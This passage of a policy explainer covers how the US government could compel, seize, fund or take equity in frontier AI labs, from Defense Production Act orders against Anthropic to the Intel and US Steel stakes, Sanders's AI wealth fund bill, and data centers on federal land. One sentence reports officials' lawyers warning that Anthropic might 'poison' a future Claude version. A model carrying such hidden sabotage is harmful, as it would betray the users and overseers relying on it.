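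A supplier can't charge the government more than its normal price for a priority order. The act also protects it from damages claims by customers whose deliveries arrive late as a result. For an AI lab, the most practical use of these orders would be to secure computing power. If a lab had too few chips to serve everyone, the Pentagon could require it to run Pentagon work first, and a bank whose service slowed down as a result couldn't sue the lab for damages. Willfully refusing an order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

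The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and President Biden used this power for his 2023 reporting rules for AI developers. The act's power to allocate materials, services and facilities is much broader as written. Presidents have seldom used it since the Cold War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

Most of these powers are temporary. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, they were due to expire on September 30 of that year. An order placed after that date is valid only if Congress has extended the act again.

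### Could the DPA force a lab to change its model?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits, so no court had to decide whether he could. That depends on exactly what the Pentagon would have ordered.

An order for the existing model on its existing terms would have been easy to defend but pointless, because Anthropic was already willing to sell on those terms. An order for the same model without the two contractual limits would have been harder to defend. Under Commerce's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term. The government could answer that the company had already loosened the policy for military customers, so its terms were negotiable. The government could also rewrite the regulation, since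 the exception isn't in the act itself.

An order under the Defense Production Act forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be the hardest to defend. The regulations let suppliers reject orders for products they don't sell, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. The government's best reply is that the act covers any person the president finds "capable" of performing the order. Trump used the act in 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold, but the company was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm. The case therefore doesn't show that the act can force an unwilling company to create something new.

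Anthropic could also argue that retraining Claude would make its engineers express views they reject, violating the First Amendment. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the case ended without a ruling.

Even if the Pentagon had won in court, it might not have gotten a model it could trust. If officials believed their lawyers' later warning that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude, they had little reason to order the company to build one against its will. The Defense Production Act works well for goods a buyer can inspect on delivery, such as steel plate or masks, but much less well for a product whose faults may stay hidden until someone relies on it.

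### Seizure and the steel mills

If an order doesn't get the government what it needs from a lab, a president might try to seize the lab. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Steel Seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a planned strike. He said a stoppage would endanger soldiers. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure.

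Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He argued that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Truman's seizure fell in the weakest category. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power for presidents to seize plants in labor disputes. It had also passed two statutes that allowed some seizures under set procedures, which Truman didn't follow.

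One of those statutes was the DPA, whose seizure power Congress let expire in 1953. The other is still in force as part of the Military Selective Service Act. It lets the president take over and run a company's plant or other facility if the company refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The act covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the forces' use. A court might accept that a purely military version of Claude qualifies, but the general model that millions of people use almost certainly does not. The president would need a new law for a full takeover.

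If Congress passed a law authorizing the seizure of a lab, *Youngstown* would offer the lab little protection, because the case is mostly about who in government can order a seizure and leaves open what Congress and the president can do together.

The seizure of a lab might also be harder to reverse than the seizure of the steel mills, which Truman returned after the ruling. Officials who seized a lab could copy its weights within hours. A judge could order them to delete every copy, but the lab would have trouble confirming that they had.

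### What would the government owe?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually award fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a model's value to an intelligence agency wouldn't by itself increase the payment. The government may pay long after the taking.

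If the government took only part of what a lab owns, a court could compare the company's value before and after:

$$\text{compensation} = V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}$$

If the government copied a model's weights and used them only on classified networks, the lab would still have the weights and most of its customers, so its loss might be small even if training had cost billions. If officials gave the copy to rival companies, the lab could lose nearly everything the model would have earned. In a complete takeover, $V_{\text{after}}$, the value left to the owners, is zero. Compensation for a takeover of Anthropic at its first-day market value of roughly $1.75 trillion would equal about a quarter of annual federal spending.

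The weights alone are much harder to price. Labs rarely sell the weights of their best models, so a court would have few sales to compare. The cost of training is easier to establish, but a competitor may match the model for far less a year later. Future profits depend on how long the model stays ahead, which nobody knows. The Supreme Court saw a similar difficulty in 1952. The government argued that the steel companies could claim money afterwards, but the Court found that the damage from running someone else's business might be impossible to measure.

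Congress could set a compensation formula in advance. When the government took over the railroads during the First World War, it paid their owners based on the railroads' average income over the three years to June 1917. That was reasonable for a mature industry, but a payment based on past income would be far below the market price of a young lab that has spent heavily and grown fast. Its shareholders would have a strong case for more.

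### Would the staff leave?

Opponents of a takeover argue that compensation hardly matters because the government would be buying a lab without its staff. A lab's value lies largely in a few thousand people whom competitors would quickly hire, and the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude generally stops the government from forcing civilians to work. The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 supports this argument.

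But OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A determined state could limit such alternatives by taking over every large American lab at once, or by restricting the chips available to new ones. It could treat researchers' knowledge as controlled technology, which would make it a crime to work for a foreign lab without a license. It could also match researchers' pay and honor their shares. Congress has drafted specialists before, conscripting doctors into the armed forces between 1950 and 1973.

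These measures would stop many people from joining a competitor, but they wouldn't make anyone do good research. A manager can see whether a drafted surgeon is operating, but can't easily tell whether a researcher is holding back their best ideas. Tighter security would also remove some staff. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

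Whether AI researchers stayed after a seizure would depend largely on why the government had stepped in. The steelworkers' union supported Truman's seizure and called off its strike because it expected a better deal from the government than from the companies. Researchers might stay if the country was in a war they supported, or if they thought private labs had become too dangerous. They would be less likely to stay if the government wanted to remove limits they believed in, as the court brief OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic suggests.

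The threat that researchers will resign is a serious obstacle for a government that wants to keep a lab at the frontier for years. It is a weaker obstacle for a government that wants to use an existing model, because running a model takes far fewer people than developing the next one. A government that only wanted to shut a lab down wouldn't need the researchers at all.

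## Government as shareholder

A government that wants influence over a lab without driving away its researchers can become a part owner. What it gains depends on the terms of the shares. Shares can provide a financial return through dividends and any rise in their price. They can also carry votes, which are counted with those of other shareholders, or vetoes, which let the holder block particular decisions alone. Some investors also negotiate a board seat or a right to internal information.

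A company can grant any of these rights without the others. In 2025, the US government acquired a right to income from the chipmaker Intel with almost no control over the company, while its deal with US Steel gave it control but no income.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take up to 433.3 million Intel shares, about 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price. Intel had already been awarded this money as grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The government paid out the remaining grant money in exchange for the shares.

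Under the final terms of its deal with Intel, the Commerce Department holds voting shares but must vote them for the board's nominees and recommendations, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22. It can vote freely on proposals that would breach the agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government, or stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. It has no board seat and no special right to information. In practice, the stake strengthens Intel's existing directors, because a large block of votes now backs them against other shareholders. A few days before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the government's shares would be non-voting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

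The government also gave up some control. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, the new deal removed three conditions of the grants: project milestones, workforce requirements and a government share of the cash from successful projects. Such conditions can give officials more say over a company than owning a tenth of its shares. Some CHIPS Act limits stayed in place, including restrictions on expanding in certain foreign countries.

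One term of the deal works almost like a veto over the sale of Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's stake in the business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the company sold new shares to investors at $95 in August 2026. At that price, selling the foundry would have given the government a gain of about $18 billion at other shareholders' expense. Intel is free to sell, but its shareholders have a strong reason to object.

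*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the government's stake in Intel was worth $42 billion by July 2026. That figure includes shares still in escrow, which Intel releases as it receives money from a military chip program. By contrast, the government lost roughly $10 billion on the General Motors shares it bought after the 2008 financial crisis, according to OPB.

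### The golden share in US Steel

President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, but President Trump allowed the purchase in June 2025 in exchange for a golden share that pays the government nothing. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto decisions such as closing plants, moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review.

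The government threatened to use its veto within months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing raw steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, where about 800 people worked. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*, Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company backed down. The golden share carries no income, so blocking the plan cost the government nothing, even if keeping the plant running made US Steel less profitable.

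The powers are unusually personal. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) wrote, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock," and named a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director. PublicSource reports that the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments when anyone else is president. A golden share in an AI lab on these terms, with a veto over its model releases, would let one politician decide which of the lab's models the public could use.

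The Harvard article defends golden shares as more flexible than fixed rules, because a company can try to persuade the government not to use a veto. That would be useful for AI, where a rule written today may make little sense in a year. But flexibility makes it hard for a company to know what it may do, and a president could use a veto to extract unrelated favors.

### The proposals of 2026

No US government stake in a frontier lab existed when these deals closed, but Sam Altman had already suggested one. He raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS reporting cited in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets," a stake in AI-driven growth. Reports then suggested that OpenAI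 could donate shares to start the fund, according to *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, a critical analysis from the center-right American Action Forum.

On June 5 Trump told reporters of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and said of the AI companies, "I have spoken to all of them." He expected people to like AI better if they shared in its success. The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reported that Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

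The Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. A person familiar with the talks said in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that they were very preliminary, and OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the idea a "political move" to win favor with the administration. That suspicion is reasonable, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. But Altman had been promoting a government stake for more than a year, so the release dispute can't fully explain the proposal.

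Anthropic has supported the idea of public stakes in AI but has not publicly offered its own shares. It has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI," according to Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. An Anthropic paper quoted by Axios favors "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," which would give people investments before AI affects their incomes, with priority for workers in exposed jobs. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out."

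The voluntary plans seem to have produced little. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published in late August, found that the White House had released no details as of July. Neither OpenAI nor the administration appears to have announced a deal since. When Anthropic went public in November, it reserved none of its five classes of stock for the government.

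### Sanders's 50 percent levy

Senator Sanders wants to compel AI companies to hand over stock. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates should benefit humanity. His bill, introduced on June 18, would impose a tax of half the equity of any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. The bill's definition of AI covers chips, large data centers and advanced robots as well as models, so the tax would reach far beyond the labs.

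The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the shares to a fund under a new seven-member commission. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in an AI company. The commission would use its votes to elect directors to each company's board and would publish how it voted every three months.

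Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, even where a public benefit corporation's balancing duty would otherwise restrict them. The table compares the rights in the bill with those in the two existing deals.

| | Income | Votes | Vetoes | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | About 9.9% at the time of the deal | Yes, but nearly always with the board | None | None |
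| US Steel golden share | None | Only to choose its own director | Plant closures and other listed decisions | One |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | 50% | None listed, but half the votes can block a majority | As many as its shares can elect |

The bill requires the company to issue the new shares in the same proportions as its existing classes. This would have strange results at labs controlled through a special class of shares. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders each hold their special votes through a single share. Read literally, the bill would give the government a second share of each class. The trust and the government would then have to agree on the directors the trust now chooses alone, and would deadlock if they disagreed. The OpenAI Foundation would face the same problem with the special shares that let it appoint OpenAI's directors.

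The bill would also break up some companies. Within 90 days, an AI business would have to separate from any other business, so Google DeepMind would have to leave Alphabet and xAI would have to leave SpaceX. A company with other businesses couldn't hold an AI company, which might force Amazon and Microsoft to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund could initially pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That is consistent with paying out 5 percent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, among roughly 340 million people. Finding the cash would be harder. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to a report cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and a company losing that much is unlikely to pay dividends.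 The fund could sell shares, but that would shrink the public's stake. It could also press profitable companies to pay larger dividends, but that would leave them less to invest.

A voluntary 5 percent stake would pay far less. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, the stake would be worth $87.5 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $13.

### How new shares dilute existing owners

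Both OpenAI's reported offer and the Sanders bill would probably use new shares. The bill requires them, while the terms of the OpenAI offer are not public. New shares take nothing from an existing holder directly, but they make each old share a smaller part of the company. If the government ends up with a fraction $f$ of the enlarged company, someone who held a fraction $s$ before now holds

$$s' = s(1-f)$$

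Suppose a shareholder owns 22.5 percent of OpenAI, somewhat less than the Foundation held after the 2025 recapitalization. If the government receives new shares equal to 5 percent of the new total, this shareholder's stake falls to about 21.4 percent ($22.5 \times 0.95$).

Under the Sanders bill, the government's 50 percent stake is measured "immediately after the tax has been paid," so the government must own half of the company once the new shares are included. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue 100 more, and the 22.5 percent holder would fall to 11.25 percent. Measuring the 50 percent before the new issue would dilute existing shareholders much less, as the last row of the table shows.

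| | New shares for every 100 old ones | Government's stake | 22.5% holder falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the enlarged company | 5.3 | 5% | 21.4% |
| Sanders's bill: 50% after the new issue | 100 | 50% | 11.25% |
| For comparison: 50% of the old total | 50 | 33.3% | 15% |

The bill would also tax later share issues, although Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax. Whenever a company gave stock to employees or sold it to investors, it would have to issue matching shares to the government. Labs raise a great deal of money by selling stock, and each sale would dilute their owners about twice as much as it does now.

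If a company gives away new shares, its existing owners' stakes shrink in value as well as percentage. The OpenAI Foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion in December 2026. Giving the government a free 5 percent stake would cost the Foundation around $8 billion if its holdings shrank in proportion. The Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask what its mission gained in return. OpenAI could answer that sharing AI's profits with the public serves its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. That argument is plausible, but would be stronger if the money also reached people outside the United States.

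Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, which would hurt households that had come to rely on its payments.

### Would a government with shares regulate less strictly?

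As Kalash warned, a government that owns shares in a lab has a financial reason to go easy on it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. The conflict goes beyond regulation. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

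One proposal would give the government nonvoting shares held by an independent fund. Officials couldn't use these shares to run the company, but they would still have a reason to be lenient because the shares would still produce income. The US Steel golden share, by contrast, creates no financial reason for leniency, but officials can use it without worrying about the cost to the company.

Making the fund independent would reduce the conflict between owning shares in AI labs and regulating them. If the officials who test models never handle the shares, and their budgets don't depend on the returns, they have little to gain personally from a rising share price. But the president appoints the heads of the regulators and would also want the fund to do well. Norway's main oil fund avoids much of this conflict by investing only abroad, where Norwegian officials don't write the rules, but a US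 fund created to hold shares in American labs could not do the same.

The size of the stake matters too. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so it benefits when a profitable lab earns more. Adding a shareholder's claim on what remains gives a rough measure of its total interest in each extra dollar of profit:

$$0.21 + 0.05 \times 0.79 \approx 0.25 \qquad\qquad 0.21 + 0.50 \times 0.79 \approx 0.61$$

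A 5 percent stake would raise the government's share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents, while the 50 percent stake Sanders proposed would nearly triple it. By this measure, a small nonvoting stake changes the government's incentives only modestly. But corporate tax applies to every company, whereas a stake in a few labs gives officials a reason to protect those labs from competitors. Equal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reduce favoritism among the three, but all three would still have an advantage over a new company.

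Voters could also come to oppose strict rules. If every household received AI dividends, or every child had an account holding AI stock, a rule that hurt the labs would cost voters money. A 2 percent fall in the value of a $1.75 trillion company would reduce a 50 percent public stake by $17.5 billion, or about $51 a person. Trump's hope that payments would make people like AI better depends on the same effect. Putting the shares in personal accounts would take them out of officials' hands but give voters a stronger reason to oppose strict rules.

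The American Action Forum worries instead that a government with directors at every lab would manage the whole industry rather than let the companies compete. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but directors who answer to the same commission might act alike without being told to. People who fear a dangerous race between labs might welcome weaker competition. Sanders does too, up to a point, since he wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down." A nonvoting fund, the usual remedy for the conflict of interest, would not give them that ability, so it would remove one of his main reasons for wanting public ownership.

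Even the government's present stakes lack basic safeguards. Roytburg counts 30 deals worth $26.7 billion across at least four agencies, with no single public list. The 2008 rescue fund, by contrast, had its own inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. Ethics filings also showed that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March 2026, while the government was a large shareholder in the company. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets. An independent fund would do little about a president's private investments.

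### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposes public ownership because of the power it would give the government. He accused AI executives of frightening people about jobs and joked that he could almost support the Sanders bill as a "stupidity tax." But he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He believed a government that owned and controlled AI could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make access to services depend on approved behavior. He expected conservatives to be among the targets.

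These objections are much stronger for some stakes than for others. Half the votes and a block of directors could let a future government press a lab to change what its models tell people. Intel-style shares, which the government must vote as the board recommends, would give officials very little power to do that. Refusing to own shares also wouldn't prevent the government from pressuring a lab. It owned none of Anthropic when the Pentagon tried to make the company drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Sacks is right that ownership can make such pressure easier to apply and harder for outsiders to see.

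### Can the president take a stake without Congress?

In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven argues that an executive order can't create one. Roytburg finds that, of the agencies that hold the government's current stakes, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for projects abroad. Intel warned its investors that courts or Congress could later decide that its deal was "unauthorized, void or voidable." A court may never rule on whether the deal was legal, because someone would first have to show that it harmed them.

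The Intel deal would be hard to copy at an AI lab. Intel was waiting for CHIPS Act money that the government could turn into an investment, and the leading labs have no comparable grants. The administration has also used the Defense Production Act to take stakes in companies, according to the American Action Forum, but most of that act's powers are temporary.

The legal provision behind the US Steel golden share has no expiry date, but it covers only foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can set conditions on a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and it can review some smaller foreign investments in sensitive technology. A large foreign investment in a lab could therefore give the president a chance to demand a golden share. The conditions would have to address a risk created by that investment, and that risk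 might not justify a general veto over the lab's models.

A gift of OpenAI's shares looks easier because federal law already lets the Treasury and Commerce departments accept property that helps them do their work, and either could argue that the shares qualify. But sending the income to every household would go well beyond a department's ordinary work and would almost certainly need a new law. The American Action Forum thinks Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest and spend the money. The gift also may not be entirely voluntary. *Wind of change*, by the blogger betterthanrandom, compares it to the mafia offering protection, since a lab's main reason to give is to stay on good terms with the administration.

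Sanders's bill would supply the missing authority, but it would face a constitutional challenge. Betterthanrandom argues that taking half a company's stock is a seizure of property for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment. Sanders's best defense is that the bill imposes a tax, and courts rarely treat taxes as seizures. A judge might still doubt that a demand for voting shares and board seats is a tax, because it is partly meant to gain control. Courts are unlikely to face the question soon. The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

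## Public money, public land and national infrastructure

Governments can also support AI without taking shares, by providing research money, land, credit or tax relief. The leading American labs have received little federal cash apart from contract payments. More of the public support goes to the companies that build their data centers and power plants, so the conditions attached to it often bind a landlord or an electricity company and impose little on the lab.

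### What the state can ask for in return

| Support | What the government can require | If the recipient breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Reports on spending and results, and a free license to inventions and data | The agency can stop payment or demand money back |
| Joint research with a national laboratory | Shared results and a license to inventions | The laboratory can end the work |
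| Lease of federal land | Rent or services, and environmental safeguards | The government can end the lease |
| Loan or loan guarantee | Fees, collateral and financial reports | The government can claim the collateral |
| Tax credit | Spending on qualifying property, sometimes with limits on foreign expansion | The company repays some or all of the credit |

A company can usually keep the patents on inventions it makes with a federal grant, but it must report the inventions and let the government use them for free. But the Energy Department owns the inventions large companies make with its funding unless it waives that right. If an owner doesn't put a grant-funded invention to use, an agency can license it to someone else. Congress created this power in 1980, and no agency had used it as of 2024.

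Patents matter less to a frontier lab than its models' weights, which it keeps secret. Standard grant terms let the government copy and use data that a recipient produces with the grant money. A court might decide that such data includes the weights of a model trained with that money, which gives labs a good reason to pay for their own training runs.

The Energy Department's national laboratories can lend a company staff and equipment under a cooperative research agreement, but they can't pay it. The company can negotiate an exclusive license to what the laboratory's staff invent, while the government keeps the right to use it. The department can also make more flexible research deals under *42 U.S.C. § 7256* (OpenJurist), which lets it keep commercially sensitive results secret for five years, or up to 30 if the technology needs that long to reach the market.

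The same statute covers leases of land at sites the department is closing or converting. A lease can last at most ten years, but the energy secretary can include an option to renew for longer if it serves national security or the public interest. The rent can be below market value, and a tenant can pay it by guarding or maintaining the property. Environmental officials must agree that the lease is safe, but the department can go ahead if they don't answer within 60 days.

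With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a lender if the borrower doesn't. The Energy Department's loan office can cover up to 80 percent of an energy project's cost. In November 2025 it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's power, but only Constellation has to repay the loan. The American Action Forum notes that agencies have also converted some loans into shares.

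Tax relief gives officials the least control. A federal credit covers 35 percent of the cost of a chip factory, and a company that greatly expands chipmaking in China within ten years may have to repay it. In October 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), asked the White House to help extend the credit to AI data centers. If the full $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to spend on data centers had qualified, the credit would have cost taxpayers $175 billion without giving the government any right to test a model or delay its release.

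### Stargate

President Trump announced those plans, known as Stargate, at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies said they would invest $100 billion at first and aim for $500 billion over four years, according to Fortune (2025). Private investors own Stargate, although the White House setting made it look like a government program. OECD's *The Stargate Project* (2026) lists the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi.

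Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* that Altman told colleagues the two companies would each commit $19 billion to Stargate. SoftBank was also responsible for borrowing part of the first $100 billion, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Trump promised executive orders to help the data centers get enough energy, but the government put in no money and received no shares.

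Stargate has become OpenAI's name for a collection of sites with different owners. At some of them, OpenAI is only a tenant. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had joined SoftBank in investing $1 billion in SB Energy, a SoftBank company, and had signed a lease with SB Energy for a data center that SB Energy would build (OpenAI, 2026).

### Data centers on Energy Department land

The federal government's most direct contribution to OpenAI's data centers is land. In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites as possible homes for AI data centers, and in July it picked four to offer to developers first. Progress has been uneven:

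- At Paducah in Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield and the power company NextEra plan a campus with more than $100 billion of private money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).
- At Savannah River in South Carolina, the contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease. NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, stressed that this was not a final award.
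- At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the department asked for proposals and then didn't accept them, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sought tenants at Oak Ridge whose projects could help meet the computing needs of the neighboring national laboratory. Bidders had to disclose foreign connections, and the department planned to judge bids partly on the "return to the Government." The request's objectives covered energy, science and national security, but not testing the AI models that tenants would train there.

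OpenAI has signed up for a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. SB Energy will build and own the data center on a mix of private and federal land, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. OpenAI plans to use about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. In November 2025 the Department of Energy proposed leasing 189 acres there under the statute that limits leases to ten years (*CX-270875*, 2025). Unless SB Energy has a firm right to renew that lease, the government could gain leverage over OpenAI halfway through its tenancy.

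The power supply involves more public money than the land does, though much of it is foreign. Japan agreed to provide $33.3 billion for gas plants at the site as part of a trade deal, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Under the deal's general terms, the two countries split a project's cash equally until Japan has received a set amount, and the United States then takes 90 percent. If those terms apply in Ohio, the US government will profit from selling power to a campus that OpenAI rents.

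SB Energy is also spending $4.2 billion on power lines and has promised to make spare electricity available to the grid. OpenAI says it will publish yearly reports on local hiring, water and energy. These commitments are useful to the people of southern Ohio, but they cover the data center, not the AI inside it. The department said only that the data center "could" support research in areas such as fusion and national security.

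### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the Energy Department's program to speed up scientific research with AI. By December 18, 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding with the department. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them.

These memorandums are more like introductions than contracts. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum that sets up information sharing and leaves specific projects to later agreements. Those agreements would set the conditions on inventions, data and access. EnergyNow (2025) reported that Anthropic offered Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for the national laboratories.

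Some of the cooperation was already under way. OpenAI had installed models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories share. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had also tested frontier models on problems from their own fields. The laboratories got strong models, and the AI labs learned from the scientists' feedback where those models failed, which is valuable even without payment.

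The agreements gave the labs little security, because a memorandum of this kind doesn't oblige the government to keep using a model. Ten weeks after the signing, Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology covered the Energy Department too.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in a Wall Street Journal interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" for financing AI chips. A backstop is a government promise, stated or assumed, to cover a company's debts or losses if the company cannot. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the exchange in a letter to Altman.

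Friar retracted the remark the same day, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." On November 6 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that others would replace any that failed (Dataconomy, 2025). Altman also said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

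In Lehane's October letter, OpenAI had also requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of scarce supplies such as transformers and copper, along with the tax credit for data centers. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren said OpenAI wanted guarantees that could prop up its own data centers. That overstates the October request, since the guarantees would have gone to suppliers. But cheaper equipment would have helped OpenAI, and Warren's January letter quotes an earlier request, from March 2025, for tax credits and loans for companies "building AI infrastructure."

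Warren had good reason to ask who would pay if OpenAI ran short. The company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years. Using its own hopeful projections, Warren counted revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years:

$$1{,}400 - (100 + 5 \times 200) = 300 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The calculation leaves out revenue before 2028 and money from investors, which would shrink the gap, and salaries and all other costs, which would widen it.

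Sacks's answer is convincing for OpenAI's customers, who could switch to Claude or Gemini, but less convincing for lenders. By late 2025, OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it, and a rival's success wouldn't repay those loans. If a failure threatened banks or pension funds, a future administration might find it hard to keep Sacks's promise of no federal bailout.

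Nvidia has provided the sort of guarantee for the Ohio campus that Friar wanted from the government. It agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments under certain conditions, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). It will also be the site's only chip supplier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that this was circular financing, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent. But OpenAI would be most likely to miss its payments in a general AI slump, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling too.

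### Fannie Mae and the assumed guarantee

Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, shows how a government guarantee can affect a company even when the government denies giving one. Congress created Fannie Mae as a public agency in 1938 and turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968. It bought mortgages from banks so that they could lend more. Its bonds carried a statement that the government didn't guarantee them, but investors assumed the government would never let the company fail.

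That belief made borrowing cheaper. If a company owes $D$ and would pay an interest rate of $r_{\text{alone}}$ without support but only $r_{\text{backed}}$ with it, it saves each year

$$D \times (r_{\text{alone}} - r_{\text{backed}})$$

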